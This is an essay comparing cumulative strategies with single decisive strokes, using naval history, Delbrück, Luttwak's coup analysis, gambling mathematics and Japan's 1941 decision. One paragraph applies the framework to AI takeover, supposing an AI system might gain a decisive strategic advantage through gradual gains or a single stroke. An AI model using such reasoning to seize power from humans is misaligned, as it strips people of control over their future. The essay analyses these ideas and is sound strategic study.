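# Cumulative strategies and single decisive strokes under uncertainty

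## What separates a cumulative strategy from a single decisive stroke

In a cumulative strategy, one side tries to overcome its opponent through many smaller, independent actions whose effects add up, as when a navy sinks an enemy's freighters one at a time for three years. In a single-stroke strategy, it stakes the outcome on one concentrated action that has to go more or less as planned, such as a surprise attack or a coup in which officers try to seize the capital overnight. Gamblers face a similar choice when they decide whether to spread their money over many small bets or put it all on one. The choice also matters for arguments about whether AI systems could take power from people.

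### Wylie and the Pacific War

The term "cumulative strategy" comes from J. C. Wylie, a US naval officer who joined the staff of the Naval War College in 1950. He wrote *War in the Pacific* (1951), then published an article on the same war in the US Naval Institute's journal, *Proceedings*, in April 1952. Frank Jones (2025) describes the article as a study of four strategic decisions. Wylie arrived at his distinction while discussing the last of them, how the United States used force to defeat Japan. He returned to it in his book *Military Strategy* (1967). According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book, he held that the distinction applied to air warfare as much as to naval warfare, but did not think it was adequate as a complete theory of war.

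Wylie began with the usual picture of a war, which he called sequential. CIMSEC's *Joint Action*, an essay on cooperation between armed services, reprints the passage from the book. In it, he describes a war as a series of discrete steps, each "growing naturally out of, and dependent on, the one that preceded it". If any step had gone differently, the rest of the series would have changed. His example was the two American advances across the Pacific, General Douglas MacArthur's in the southwest and Admiral Chester Nimitz's through the centre, in which capturing one group of islands opened the way to the next.

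A cumulative strategy is a "collection of lesser actions" with no such order among them. Each action is "no more than a single statistic, an isolated plus or minus". Wylie's example was the American submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping, in which one captain's failure to hit a tanker did not spoil another captain's attack the next day. Holmes writes in *Cumulative Warfare* that an analyst can draw a sequential campaign on a map as lines leading to an objective, whereas a cumulative campaign looks like paint flicked at the paper from someone's fingers.

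Wylie's definition needs two qualifications. First, his test concerns the order of actions, and actions that need no particular order can still share a weakness. A defect common to all the torpedoes can make a hundred otherwise unconnected attacks fail, so "not sequentially interdependent" is a weaker condition than statistical independence. Second, whether a strategy counts as cumulative depends on the scale at which it is examined. Each submarine attack was itself a short sequence in which the crew had to find a ship, close with it and fire. The campaign was cumulative because a failure in one attack did not make the others fail.

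### Where the single stroke fits

Wylie contrasted cumulative strategies with sequential ones and had no separate category for the single blow. Jones recounts that Wylie's 1952 article did discuss one such blow, Pearl Harbor, but under a different problem, how to start a war. Wylie thought Japan's answer was a normal one, and he quoted the naval historian Julian Corbett on Britain's old habit of improving its position by "a sudden and secret blow" before declaring war.

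A single decisive stroke is usually a sequence of steps compressed into a short time. Before Pearl Harbor, the Japanese carriers had to cross the North Pacific without meeting anyone who would raise the alarm. The American ships then had to be in port, and the torpedoes had to run in shallow water. If the carriers had met a patrol on the way, good torpedoes would have been of little help.

The steps in the island advances depended on one another in the same way, but commanders had months to change them. *The Whipsaw at Work* (Eno, 2018) describes the case of Rabaul, where about 100,000 Japanese troops had dug in. An assault would have brought very heavy losses, so MacArthur and his air commander, George Kenney, bombed the base instead of invading it. The obstacle changed the campaign but did not end it, as it might have ended a tightly timed operation. This is consistent with Wylie, who wrote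 that a different outcome at one stage would interrupt and alter the sequence, a much milder claim than that the whole plan would fail.

Dependence between steps makes a plan brittle only when the people carrying it out lack the time or the spare means to repair a step that goes wrong. A plotter who learns that the garrison commander has changed his mind may have an hour to find another garrison, while a general with the same problem may have a season.

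Some single strokes consist of simultaneous attacks rather than a chain, but all the attacks must still succeed for the result to be worth having. In a coup, for example, the plotters may seize the palace, the barracks and the broadcasting station at once, and holding only two of the three may be useless. The value of each attack depends on the others, unlike in the submarine campaign, where half the attacks could fail without changing the value of the rest.

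### Speed, dependence and size

People who discuss gradual and sudden strategies tend to conflate a campaign's speed, how much its actions depend on one another, and the size of each action, because these often go together. But each can vary without the others.

| Case | Speed | Dependence between actions | Size of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| American advances across the Pacific | Years | Strong | Large |
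| Submarine campaign against Japan | Years | Weak | Small |
| Fire-bombing of Japanese cities | Months | Weak | Large |
| Flooding a website with requests | Minutes | Weak | Tiny |
| Opening a combination lock | Seconds | Strong | Tiny |
| Military coup | Hours | Strong | Large |

A distributed denial-of-service attack on a website is the clearest case of a fast cumulative campaign. Thousands of computers send requests to one server until it can no longer respond to anyone. No single request does noticeable harm, and the attack may succeed within minutes even if a few thousand requests never arrive. The Pacific advances, by contrast, took years and were sequential throughout. A plan's slowness therefore doesn't show that it can absorb failures. If each of ten steps depends on the one before it, spreading them over a decade helps only if somebody uses the time to fix what breaks.

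Size is a harder test to apply. Wylie's definition refers to "lesser" actions, but the bombing of Japan fits the rest of the definition well, and its raids were large. Eno counts 6,960 sorties in seventeen incendiary attacks, or roughly 400 aircraft per attack. Each raid added damage whether or not the previous one had gone well. Wylie's account of Britain's war against Napoleon is somewhat similar. His September 1952 lecture, *Maritime Strategy*, describes the ten years after Trafalgar as a series of apparently disconnected efforts: economic warfare, subsidies to allies, and armies that Britain landed where Napoleon was weak and withdrew when he arrived in strength. Some of these efforts were large, but they were not ordered steps in a single plan. Of the two features in Wylie's definition, the independence of the actions matters more than their small size, which mainly helps by limiting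 the loss from any one failure.

Real campaigns mix the types. The bombers could reach Japan from the Mariana Islands only because American forces had captured those islands in 1944, at the end of a long sequence of operations. Eno treats this as a third category that Wylie missed, sequential operations with cumulative effects. But the bombing could also be described as a cumulative campaign that depended on a sequential one, which would make a third category unnecessary. Either way, it is more useful to ask which actions in a plan would lose their value if another action failed, because a label for the whole war seldom shows this.

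### Drift, threshold and compounding

Many small effects may not add up to a win, because the opponent repairs, replaces and adapts in the meantime. The drift of a campaign is the average gain or loss per action, or per period, that remains after these responses. Holmes notes that Japan's merchant fleet shrank because American submarines sank ships faster than Japanese yards could build them. He also argues that in the air campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, a count of dead militants meant little unless compared with the number of new recruits. A body count measures damage before replacement, so it can be high even when the campaign's drift is negative.

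A cumulative campaign also needs a threshold, the amount of accumulated effect at which the opponent can no longer resist or recover. Wylie wrote that the small actions pile up until, at "some unknown point", they may become critical. In a passage that Eno quotes, he wrote of Japan's collapse, "We are not, even today, able to tell precisely when that took place." By contrast, Defense.info's *Rear Admiral Wylie, Jr.’s Approach to Strategy* reports that he considered the outcomes of sequential strategies predictable.

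A leaking rowing boat shows how drift and threshold fit together. Suppose water comes in at ten litres a minute, the crew bails out eight, and the boat swamps once it holds 200 litres. The drift is two litres a minute, so the boat lasts 100 minutes. If the crew bails nine litres a minute, the boat lasts 200 minutes. If they bail eleven, it stays afloat for as long as they can keep bailing, even though the leak is no slower. When the two sides are closely matched, a slight improvement in the defence can therefore double the length of a campaign or stop it altogether. Drift is only an average, though, and one large wave may still sink a boat whose crew is keeping up overall.

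An opponent may also have more than one threshold. Holmes treats strength as the product of material resources and resolve, so it falls to zero if either does. On that view, a blockade that exhausts a people's fuel can succeed even if they never lose their resolve. Some cumulative work has no threshold at all. Holmes gives the example of police and fire services, for which no number of answered calls will end crime or fire.

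In the boat example so far, accumulation is additive, meaning that each litre has the same effect. In a real boat, it would probably be compounding, meaning that each gain raises the size or speed of later gains. Water aboard makes the boat sit lower, so waves come over the side more easily. Simple and compound interest differ in the same way. One hundred additive gains of 1 per cent double the starting amount, while one hundred compounding gains multiply it by about 2.7. After five hundred gains, the multiples are 6 and roughly 145.

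Eno describes something close to a compounding process in Japan, which he calls a "catastrophic spiral". Shipping losses cut imports of raw materials, fuel ran short, pilots could not train, and Japan became less able to defend itself. The process was strictly compounding only if this weaker defence led to more shipping losses. That is plausible, but Eno does not measure it, and part of the decline may have come from losses that added up without causing further ones.

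Compounding makes later gains depend on earlier ones, which they don't in a purely cumulative strategy. An interruption near the start therefore reduces the final total more than it would in an additive campaign, because it also removes the growth that would have followed. But later gains depend on the total so far, so no particular earlier action is indispensable. An investor who loses one year's return can carry on with less money, whereas a plotter who loses the garrison may have no plan left.

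Writers on advanced AI call one such threshold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on everyone else. AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold power over humanity's future and humans cannot take it back. Neither definition specifies how an AI system would get there. It might build up such a lead through small gains and never strike, or it might try to win everything in one stroke without having the lead first.

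## The case for accumulation

The idea that many small gains lead to victory more reliably than one great blow is older than Wylie's terms for it. Hans Delbrück, a Berlin historian, argued for a version of it in the 1880s, and his claim that Frederick the Great had fought this way angered much of the Prussian officer corps. More recent writers on great-power war and cyber conflict have reached similar conclusions from different evidence. Probability theory provides a more general argument for the idea, but that argument holds only under certain conditions.

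### Delbrück and the strategy of exhaustion

Delbrück reviewed Frederick's *Military Testament* in 1879 and concluded that the king had regarded battle as an occasional, necessary evil. German officers resented this because they saw Frederick as a forerunner of Napoleon. *The Meaning of Strategy, Part II* (2018) describes the three decades of argument that followed. Delbrück set out two kinds of strategy in an 1889 article. A strategy of annihilation (*Niederwerfungsstrategie*) tries to destroy the enemy's army in battle. A strategy of exhaustion (*Ermattungsstrategie*) wears the enemy down through accumulated pressure, and no single battle has to settle the war. *Clausewitz in English* (Bassford, 1994) explains that Delbrück thought annihilation relied almost entirely on battle, whereas a commander pursuing exhaustion was always pulled between battle and manoeuvre.

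Frederick faced a coalition of France, Austria and Russia. According to The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014), Delbrück believed Frederick's overall aim was Prussia's survival, so the king sometimes avoided battle and tired his enemies by marching back and forth from a central position. He only had to hold out until they preferred to settle, which was easier than leaving three great powers defenceless.

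Delbrück's argument is strongest for a side with limited aims like these. The Marine Corps Association's *Annihilation vs. Attrition* notes that he linked exhaustion to wars that end in an acceptable negotiated peace. Milevski (2011), in *A Collective Failure of Grand Strategy*, argues similarly about the insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, who avoided the battles that Western armies were best at winning. In his view, a cumulative strategy lets a weak side deny a stronger one control of the war without gaining control itself. The strategy may never defeat the stronger side's army, but it can lead that side to recognise that it cannot force a result and to withdraw.

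The general staff's historians replied that Frederick had fought decisive battles, against the French at Rossbach and the Austrians at Leuthen, both in 1757. That is true, but it doesn't refute Delbrück, because a king can win a battle decisively and still lack the means to destroy the coalition he is fighting. Thomas Bruscino of the US Army War College makes a more basic objection in the college's journal, War Room. He argues that the division between annihilation and attrition is incoherent, since an army can annihilate its enemy through attrition or wear it down by annihilating parts of it. This is a good reason not to classify every war as one or the other, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim on which the case for accumulation depends, that a side can win a war without any one action having to decide it.

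Delbrück's category is also broader than Wylie's. Frederick's marches and battles often depended on one another, so his campaigns were not a collection of independent actions. The American Interest names blockade and unrestricted submarine warfare as the nearest equivalents to exhaustion in the First World War, and both fit Wylie's definition much better.

### Nolan on how great powers lose wars

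Delbrück's argument rested heavily on his interpretation of one king, whereas the historian Cathal Nolan's claim in *The Allure of Battle* (2017) covers several centuries of war. Nolan traces the habit of explaining history through decisive battles back to Herodotus, who wrote that the Greeks had saved themselves from Persian conquest at Plataea in 479 BCE. Other Greeks soon insisted that the decisive battle had been Marathon. Nolan accepts that some battles, probably including Marathon, decided a great deal, but he objects to treating them as the normal way wars end.

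Cathal J. Nolan finds that battles were rarely decisive in wars between great powers from the seventeenth to the twentieth century, as the Modern War Institute's *Cathal J. Nolan, The Allure of Battle* reports. Hannibal's victory at Cannae is a much older example of a battle that did not decide a war. Generations of commanders took it as a model, but Kirkus Reviews' *The Allure of Battle* notes that it did little to prevent Rome from winning the war by attrition and destroying Carthage. On this view, even the largest battles mattered mainly because they wore down the loser's defences faster.

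Nolan's cases are good evidence that a great power can usually survive a single defeat. Great powers have reserves of soldiers, money and industry, most of which an enemy cannot reach in one battle. A small state with one army and one fortified city may have nothing left after the first battle. Nolan's record also does not cover coups, in which the plotters and the government often share the same army and capital. His cases may overrepresent long wars, because a war that ends in its first month is less likely to become one that historians rank among the great wars.

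It is also hard to separate the effect of accumulation from that of wealth in these cases. According to the New York Journal of Books' *The Allure of Battle*, Nolan finds that the side with greater resources tended to outlast its opponent even when it could not always win on the battlefield. The richer side might have won by other methods too. His findings therefore show that endurance usually decided these wars, but not that a given side would have done better by choosing a cumulative strategy, since a long war against a rich state may only delay a poor state's defeat.

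### Small gains in cyberspace

In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue for accumulation in a setting where there may be no battle to win. War on the Rocks introduces them as a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a strategist at US Cyber Command and a professor at the University of Cincinnati. They expect "cyber warfare" proper to be rare, and most of what states do in cyberspace to stay below the level of violence that would count as an armed attack.

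In the theory, states have reason to persist because their computers are always connected, which keeps their operators in "constant contact", and because software changes continually, which closes some openings for intruders and creates others. An intruder who keeps probing can use each opening as it appears, while one who waits for the perfect moment may find the opening gone. NDU Press (2023) quotes the book's central claim that states face "a structural imperative to persist", together with an incentive to exploit one another's systems short of armed attack.

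A cumulative strategy in cyberspace would typically involve actions such as stealing a design, copying a database of officials or keeping quiet access to a telephone network. Each might bring a modest gain, and failure in one need not spoil the others. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest, says that Russia, China, North Korea and Iran have worked this way for years, exploiting vulnerabilities "for cumulative gain". It argues that the United States should also try to keep the initiative, and notes that the country began doing so in 2018 under the name "persistent engagement".

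The theory explains one pattern in cyber operations well. According to a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, operations equivalent to an armed attack are rare, while consequential activity below that level has grown in scale and scope. In the paper's account, the threat of retaliation by other means appears to discourage the larger attacks. If so, an attacker can gain something from many small operations without provoking the response that a single large one would bring.

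But a count of intrusions, like a body count, leaves out what the other side repairs. A stolen password, for example, loses its value when its owner changes it. A researcher would also have to measure how much the remaining gains change the balance between the two states. The theory explains why states keep acting more convincingly than it shows that their actions add up to a strategic victory.

### Why the details wash out

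Suppose a navy sends out *n* raids, each of which sinks μ ships on average. The expected total is *n*μ, because averages add. The standard deviation, σ for a single raid, measures how far results typically fall from their average. The campaign total's deviation from *n*μ is the sum of the raids' deviations from μ. Squaring that sum gives one squared term for each raid and a product for every pair of raids. If the raids are independent, the products average out to zero, leaving only the squared terms, whose sum averages *n*σ². The standard deviation of the total is the square root of this average, σ√*n*.

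The expected number of sinkings grows in proportion to the number of raids, but the uncertainty grows only with the square root of that number, because lucky and unlucky raids partly cancel out. Four times as many raids produce four times the expected sinkings but only twice the uncertainty.

If a navy makes 400 independent raids, each with a 30 per cent chance of sinking one ship, the expected total is 120 sinkings. The standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.46, for one raid and about 9 for all 400. The normal distribution closely approximates such totals and gives about a 98.5 per cent chance of at least 100 sinkings, even though nobody can predict the result of any particular raid and each is more likely to fail than succeed.

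| Raids | Expected sinkings | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of expected sinkings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 76% |
| 100 | 30 | 4.6 | 15% |
| 400 | 120 | 9.2 | 8% |
| 1,600 | 480 | 18.3 | 4% |

The absolute spread still rises as the campaign grows. A navy that sends out 1,600 raids is less sure of the exact number of sinkings than one that sends out 100, but it is much more likely to come within 10 per cent of its forecast.

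Now suppose the navy could put the same effort into one operation with a 30 per cent chance of sinking 400 ships. The expected total is again 120, but there is a 70 per cent chance of sinking nothing. If 100 sinkings are enough to win, the many raids succeed about 98.5 per cent of the time and the single operation 30 per cent of the time. The raids are better here because 100 is well below the average of 120. If the navy needed far more than 120 sinkings, the raids' reliability would be a disadvantage.

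The details of a cumulative campaign have little effect on its total. Changing the result of the fiftieth raid changes the total by one ship, so the planner needs a good estimate of the average but does not need to know which raids will succeed. Milevski defines control in war in similar terms, as certainty about the end without certainty about the path. He thought a cumulative strategy could only deny that certainty to an enemy. The raid example suggests that it can also provide some, though only about the number of ships sunk, not about whether the enemy will then give up.

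An error in the 30 per cent estimate does not average out over many raids. If the true chance per raid is 25 per cent, the chance of at least 100 sinkings falls to about 52 per cent. Errors also do not cancel when the raids share a weakness, such as a defective torpedo.

### When gains compound

The square-root argument has to change when gains compound, as when the resources of an investor, a firm or an armed movement grow by a different random percentage in each period. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the growth in the logarithm of these resources behaves like the total in the raid example. If that growth is normally distributed with a mean of 0.08 per period and a standard deviation of 0.20, the median period brings a gain of about 8 per cent, and roughly one period in three brings a loss.

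Over 50 periods, the average total log growth is 50 × 0.08 = 4, and its standard deviation is 0.20 × √50, or about 1.4. The actor ends below its starting point only if total growth is more than 2.8 standard deviations below the average, which has a probability of about 0.2 per cent. Losses in individual periods therefore have almost no effect on whether the actor ends up ahead.

In the compounding case, growth is nearly certain, but its amount depends heavily on luck. One standard deviation of extra luck multiplies the final amount by about four. The median outcome is about 55 times the starting amount, but the 5th and 95th percentiles are about 5 and 560 times. In the raid example, the same range is only about 105 to 135 sinkings.

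This weakens the claim that details don't matter when the actor has to pass a threshold by a certain date. After 50 periods, the actor has about an 88 per cent chance of being at least ten times its starting size, but only about a 33 per cent chance of being at least a hundred times. Compounding can also separate equally good rivals. If two actors start at the same size and have the same odds but independent luck, there is about a one-in-four chance that one ends at least ten times as large as the other. More time doesn't narrow the range either. After 100 periods, the chance of an overall loss is tiny, but the 5th and 95th percentiles are about 110 and 80,000 times the starting size.

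### Learning from small failures

The argument so far assumes that every action has the same odds of success. In practice, a commander can improve the odds during a campaign of small actions, which gives it a second advantage over a single stroke. If the first of 400 raids fails, the commander can ask what went wrong and change the other 399. The failure of a single stroke may be just as informative, but the commander may have no chance to use the information.

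Suppose that the 30 per cent success rate in the raid example is the average of two methods of attack, one that works 20 per cent of the time and another that works 40 per cent of the time. The commander doesn't know which is which. Using each for 200 raids would give the same 120 expected sinkings as before. The commander could instead try each method 50 times and then use whichever did better for the remaining 300 raids. There is about a 98 per cent chance that the better method comes out ahead in the trial, and the expected total rises to about 149. Using the worse method for 50 raids in the trial loses only ten expected sinkings compared with using the better one.

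When planners learn from earlier raids, the raids are no longer strictly independent. This dependence helps the campaign, because planners can use an early failure to choose a better method for later raids.

The benefit depends on how quickly the results become clear. A submarine captain usually knows within minutes whether a torpedo has exploded. Judging how close the campaign is to its threshold is much harder, and *Renken on Ganske on Wylie* observes that victory can come quite unexpectedly. A commander may therefore become very good at sinking ships without learning whether sinking ships will win the war. The opponent learns from small attacks too, and if it learns faster, the attacker's odds will fall during the campaign.

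### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the drift is well above zero. If enemy shipyards launch 110 ships during the 400 raids, the expected net loss is only ten ships, but the standard deviation is still about nine. There is then about a 15 per cent chance that the enemy's fleet ends the campaign no smaller than it began. Because replacement removes most of the expected gain without reducing the uncertainty, a campaign with a small positive drift needs many more actions before its outcome becomes reliable.

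The case for accumulation also requires that the actions depend only weakly on one another. A few linked failures do little harm, but if most of the raids rely on the same code or informant, even a large number of them can leave the outcome uncertain.

Accumulation also takes time. In the compounding example, the chance of being below the starting value is still about 10 per cent after ten periods, compared with 0.2 per cent after fifty. Small losses tend to have little shock effect, as Holmes notes, so an opponent may carry on long after the damage has become serious. The time required was a large part of the general staff's difficulty with Delbrück. Alfred von Schlieffen, the staff's chief until the end of 1905, and his followers thought Germany lacked the economic strength for a long war, especially if Britain joined France and Russia. If they were right, Germany could not have sustained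 a strategy of exhaustion, however sound the theory was.

Finally, the actor has to survive its losses while the gains add up. Frederick kept his kingdom, but according to The American Interest, he lengthened the war by avoiding battle and left Prussia economically exhausted. The condition is stricter when gains compound, because a high average growth rate doesn't protect an actor that can lose everything in a single bad period.

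## The case for a single decisive stroke

A side that loses ground in every exchange, or that will soon run out of fuel, cannot count on winning through small gains, and it may have a better chance if it stakes everything on one operation. Soldiers and scholars of coups have made this case in practical terms. In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved a version of it for gamblers.

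### Clausewitz on concentration

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that there is "no simpler law for Strategy than to keep the forces concentrated". He thought a commander should be strong first overall and then at the decisive point, and should detach troops only for an urgent reason. He extended the rule from space to time, arguing that all the forces meant for one strategic purpose should act at once, with the whole effort ideally "compressed into one act and into one movement".

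A simple model of a firefight shows why concentrating force can help. Suppose two armies have 1,000 soldiers each, and every soldier disables enemies at the same steady rate, so an army's losses depend on how many enemies are firing at it. If one army arrives in two halves, the other can meet the first 500 with its full strength, destroy them and still have about 866 soldiers. It can then destroy the second 500 and finish with about 707. (In this model, the difference between the squares of the two armies' numbers stays constant, and 1,000² − 500² is about 866².)

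Clausewitz thought the advantage was less simple within a single battle. In his example, 1,000 soldiers face 500, with another 500 on the second side waiting out of range. The 1,000 fire twice as many shots as the 500 they face, but they stand closer together and are easier to hit. If each side loses 200, both have 800 soldiers left, but 500 of the second side's are fresh. He doubted that the larger force's losses would be so high, but he thought most experienced officers would still prefer to have the fresh troops. He therefore allowed a commander to feed forces into a battle one after another.

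Clausewitz reasoned differently about a whole campaign. Fighting wears down only the troops who take part, so extra corps that stand nearby stay intact, and their presence may even reduce everyone else's losses. A commander also cannot calculate in advance how much force a campaign will need, and any surplus can help exploit a success. Clausewitz illustrated this with Napoleon, whose superior numbers took him to Moscow in 1812. The example supports only part of the argument, since Napoleon reached the city without destroying the Russian army and did not get the peace he wanted.

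Concentration in this sense makes a blow more likely to succeed. The attacker can still have something left if the blow fails, and Clausewitz expected states to keep raising new forces during a war. The claim that an actor should sometimes strike even when failure would mean ruin is stronger and needs a different argument.

### Luttwak on seizing the state

Coup plotters cannot follow Clausewitz's advice to be strong overall, because the state they want to seize has far more soldiers than they do. *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), by the strategist Edward Luttwak, explains how they might win anyway. According to Quinlivan (1999), the book has influenced nearly everyone's thinking about coups. Luttwak defined a coup as "the infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to cut the government off from the rest of the state.

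A coup relies on the habit of obedience. Most officers and officials act on orders that reach them through the usual channels. If the plotters hold the ministry and the communications that carry those orders, they don't have to defeat the rest of the army, only keep it in barracks until a new government is giving the orders. Much of the opposition may then subside, because people who would have resisted a coup in progress may not want to rebel against an established government.

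The most dangerous period for the plotters comes after they have shown themselves and before they have the authority of the state. They are trying to take over the government while already using it to control the country, and resistance in one place encourages resistance elsewhere. Their drift is negative during this period, so their position gets worse every hour. Two thousand soldiers may hold a capital for a night against 500 guards, but they can't hold it for a week against 50,000 troops. The Worthy House, a book-review site, quotes Luttwak's two main requirements for this period, "maximum speed" and the full neutralisation of the opposition.

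Luttwak's argument depends on the state having controls that a small group can seize. The Worthy House reports that he thought a coup feasible only where a small fraction of the population took part in politics, the country was truly independent, and it had a real political centre. Where courts, regional governments and a large bureaucracy hold power of their own, plotters who capture the capital may control little else.

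### Bold play and unit bets

Dubins and Savage studied a gambler who keeps betting until she reaches a fixed sum or goes broke. Suppose she has 50 units, needs 100, and can bet any whole number of units at even money. On an American roulette wheel, 18 of the 38 pockets are red, so a bet on red wins about 47.4 per cent of the time. She can stake all 50 units at once, or bet one unit at a time until she has 100 or nothing.

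Siegrist's article *How to Gamble If You Must*, named after the book, derives the chance of success for unit bets. If *p* is the chance of winning a bet and *q* the chance of losing it, a gambler who starts with *x* units reaches *a* units with probability ((*q*/*p*)^*x* − 1) / ((*q*/*p*)^*a* − 1). If she starts halfway to the goal, this simplifies to 1 / (1 + (*q*/*p*)^*x*).

At roulette, *q*/*p* is 10/9, and 10/9 to the 50th power is about 194. Unit bets therefore succeed about 0.5 per cent of the time, while a single bet of everything succeeds 47 per cent of the time. If the chance of winning each bet rises to 51 per cent, *q*/*p* falls to 49/51, and its 50th power is about 0.135. Unit bets then succeed about 88 per cent of the time and the single bet 51 per cent. The same formula applies to larger fixed bets if one unit is defined as the size of each bet.

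| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching 100 at roulette odds | Chance of reaching 100 at 51% odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.5% | 88% |
| 5 units | 26% | 60% |
| 10 units | 37% | 55% |
| 25 units | 45% | 52% |
| 50 units | 47% | 51% |

The total amount staked explains both columns. At roulette, the gambler loses an average of one unit for every 19 she stakes. Unit bets take about 940 rounds on average, so she stakes about 940 units and loses about 49.5 of her 50. With a single bet, she stakes only 50 units and loses about 2.6 on average. Because she always finishes with either 100 units or nothing, her average final sum is also her percentage chance of success. With a 51 per cent chance of winning each bet, she gains an average of one unit for every 50 she stakes, and unit bets last about 1,904 rounds. She now benefits from staking more in total, and small bets let her do that without going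 broke early.

Dubins and Savage proved that when the odds are below even, no strategy beats bold play, in which the gambler always stakes everything she has or the amount she needs to reach the goal, whichever is smaller. In *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, Schweinsberg cites Ross's result that unit bets are best when the odds are better than even and bets must be whole units. At even odds, every strategy gives the gambler with 50 units a 50 per cent chance of reaching the goal.

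The proof tests whether a gambler following a given strategy could improve her chances by changing her next bet and then returning to the strategy. If no such change helps from any starting sum, longer or more complicated departures don't help either. Siegrist shows that bold play passes this test when the odds are even or worse, and that unit bets pass it when the odds are even or better.

This result reverses the square-root argument for accumulation, because predictability helps a side that gains on average but hurts one that loses. Over 940 unit bets at roulette, the expected loss is about 49 units, with a standard deviation of about 31. For one bet of 50 units, the expected loss is 2.6, with a standard deviation of about 50. A side that loses on average can come out ahead only if luck outweighs its expected loss, which is much more likely with a single large bet. In this model, the choice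 between many small actions and one large one therefore depends on whether the side gains or loses on average.

Bold play may require more than one bet. A gambler with 25 units has to win twice in a row, which happens about 22 per cent of the time at roulette. A gambler with 75 units stakes 25, and if she loses, she still has 50 to stake on a second attempt. Her chance of success is about 72 per cent, compared with 7 per cent with unit bets. Being three-quarters of the way to a goal is therefore no reason to go on taking small steps if each step loses on average. Random's *Optimal Strategies*, an online chapter on the same game, describes infinitely many other strategies that do exactly as well as bold play, though some take much longer. All those it lists still stake everything when the gambler has half her target.

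Small errors in estimating the odds matter much more to the cautious gambler than to one who stakes everything on a single bet. The roulette odds and the 51 per cent odds differ by less than four percentage points, but that difference raises the chance of success with unit bets from 0.5 to 88 per cent. Even after 100 bets, the cautious gambler could not reliably tell which game she was playing, because the standard deviation of the share she has won is about five points. If she thought the two games equally likely, unit bets would give her about a 44 per cent chance of success and the single bet about 49 per cent. A commander who cannot tell whether a war of attrition is narrowly favourable or narrowly unfavourable is in a similar position.

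### When the window is closing

A deadline can make larger bets sensible even when the odds are good. *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) considers a gambler who wants to turn 100 units into 200 and wins 60 per cent of her bets. Betting one unit at a time is almost certain to succeed but takes about 500 rounds on average. Betting everything at once takes a single round and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If she stakes about a tenth of her current money each time, she succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time in about 45 rounds.

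A gambler facing a strict deadline can find the best stakes by working backwards from the last round. With one round left, if she has half of what she needs, she must stake everything. With two left, she picks the stake that gives her the best chance over both rounds, and she can work out each earlier stake in the same way. In the game with 51 per cent odds and a limit of 100 rounds, a gambler making one-unit bets has less than one chance in 100,000 of turning 50 units into 100. Ten-unit bets succeed about 54 per cent of the time, slightly more often than staking everything at once. A deadline therefore favours larger bets, but a single stroke is better than every alternative only when the deadline is very short.

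The argument is stronger when the odds themselves are getting worse. Japan's leaders believed they faced both problems in 1941. In July, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Franklin Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's assets in the United States. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, estimates that the resulting embargo cut off 80 per cent of the oil Japan needed. Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, a chapter of US Army history, reports that Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor there was enough oil for a year and a half of war. The president of the Planning Board, which ran the war economy, expected Japan to collapse within two years because of the blockade.

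The naval balance was also about to worsen for Japan. Record gives Japan's naval tonnage in late 1941 as 70 per cent of America's. The Japanese projected from building programmes already under way that this would fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. The United States would also build 37,500 combat aircraft in 1944, compared with 1,400 in 1941. If war was coming anyway, Japan's chances were better in 1941 than in any later year.

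The same reasoning shaped the plan of attack. According to Morton, the Japanese navy preferred to advance one step at a time from the Philippines through Borneo, Java and Sumatra to Malaya. The army objected that this would give the Allies time to strengthen their defences before the Japanese reached the main objectives. The two services agreed to attack the Philippines and Malaya at the same time, and in October the navy added Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's proposed strike on Pearl Harbor. The chiefs of staff had already asked for a decision by 15 October, citing dwindling supplies, the weather and the time they needed to deploy their forces.

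Many historians have called the decision irrational. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted by Record, disagrees and describes it as "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". The closing window was real, but it was only a reason to fight in 1941 rather than 1943, not a reason to prefer war to a settlement. Nagano doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory before the oil ran out, and that summer he advised leaving the alliance with Germany and Italy and coming to terms with the United States. Those terms included giving up the war in China, which the army refused to do.

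The assumption that war was inevitable also had weaker support than the figures for ships and oil. Record finds that Japan's leaders seem not to have appreciated how hard it would have been for Roosevelt to get Congress to declare war if Japan had attacked only British and Dutch colonies. Japan's attack on American forces, which was meant to forestall a war with the United States, removed that difficulty.

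Japan's plan also did not promise to decide the war in one stroke. Japan would seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, fortify a ring of islands and defend it until the United States preferred to negotiate. Yamamoto had warned in 1940 that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year", but had no confidence in a war of two or three years. The opening attacks could give Japan the means to fight a longer war, but they could not make the Americans stop fighting. In gambling terms, even if Japan won its first large bet, it would still be far from its goal and face worse odds on every later bet.

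### What the gambling model leaves out

The gambler in the theorem cares only about reaching 100 units. Finishing with 99, or walking away with her original 50, is no better for her than finishing with nothing. Suppose she values success at 100, ruin at 0 and her present position at 60. The single bet at roulette is worth about 47 on average, so she should keep her money. If she values her present position at only 20, she should bet. Japan's leaders rated a settlement on American terms close to ruin, and their case for the attack depended on this judgement as much as on their estimate of the odds.

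Failure can also be worse than going broke. If plotters who fail will be executed, and they value that outcome at −100, a coup with the roulette odds is worth about −5 to them. Bold play would still give them the best chance of taking power, but most of them would be better off not attempting a coup.

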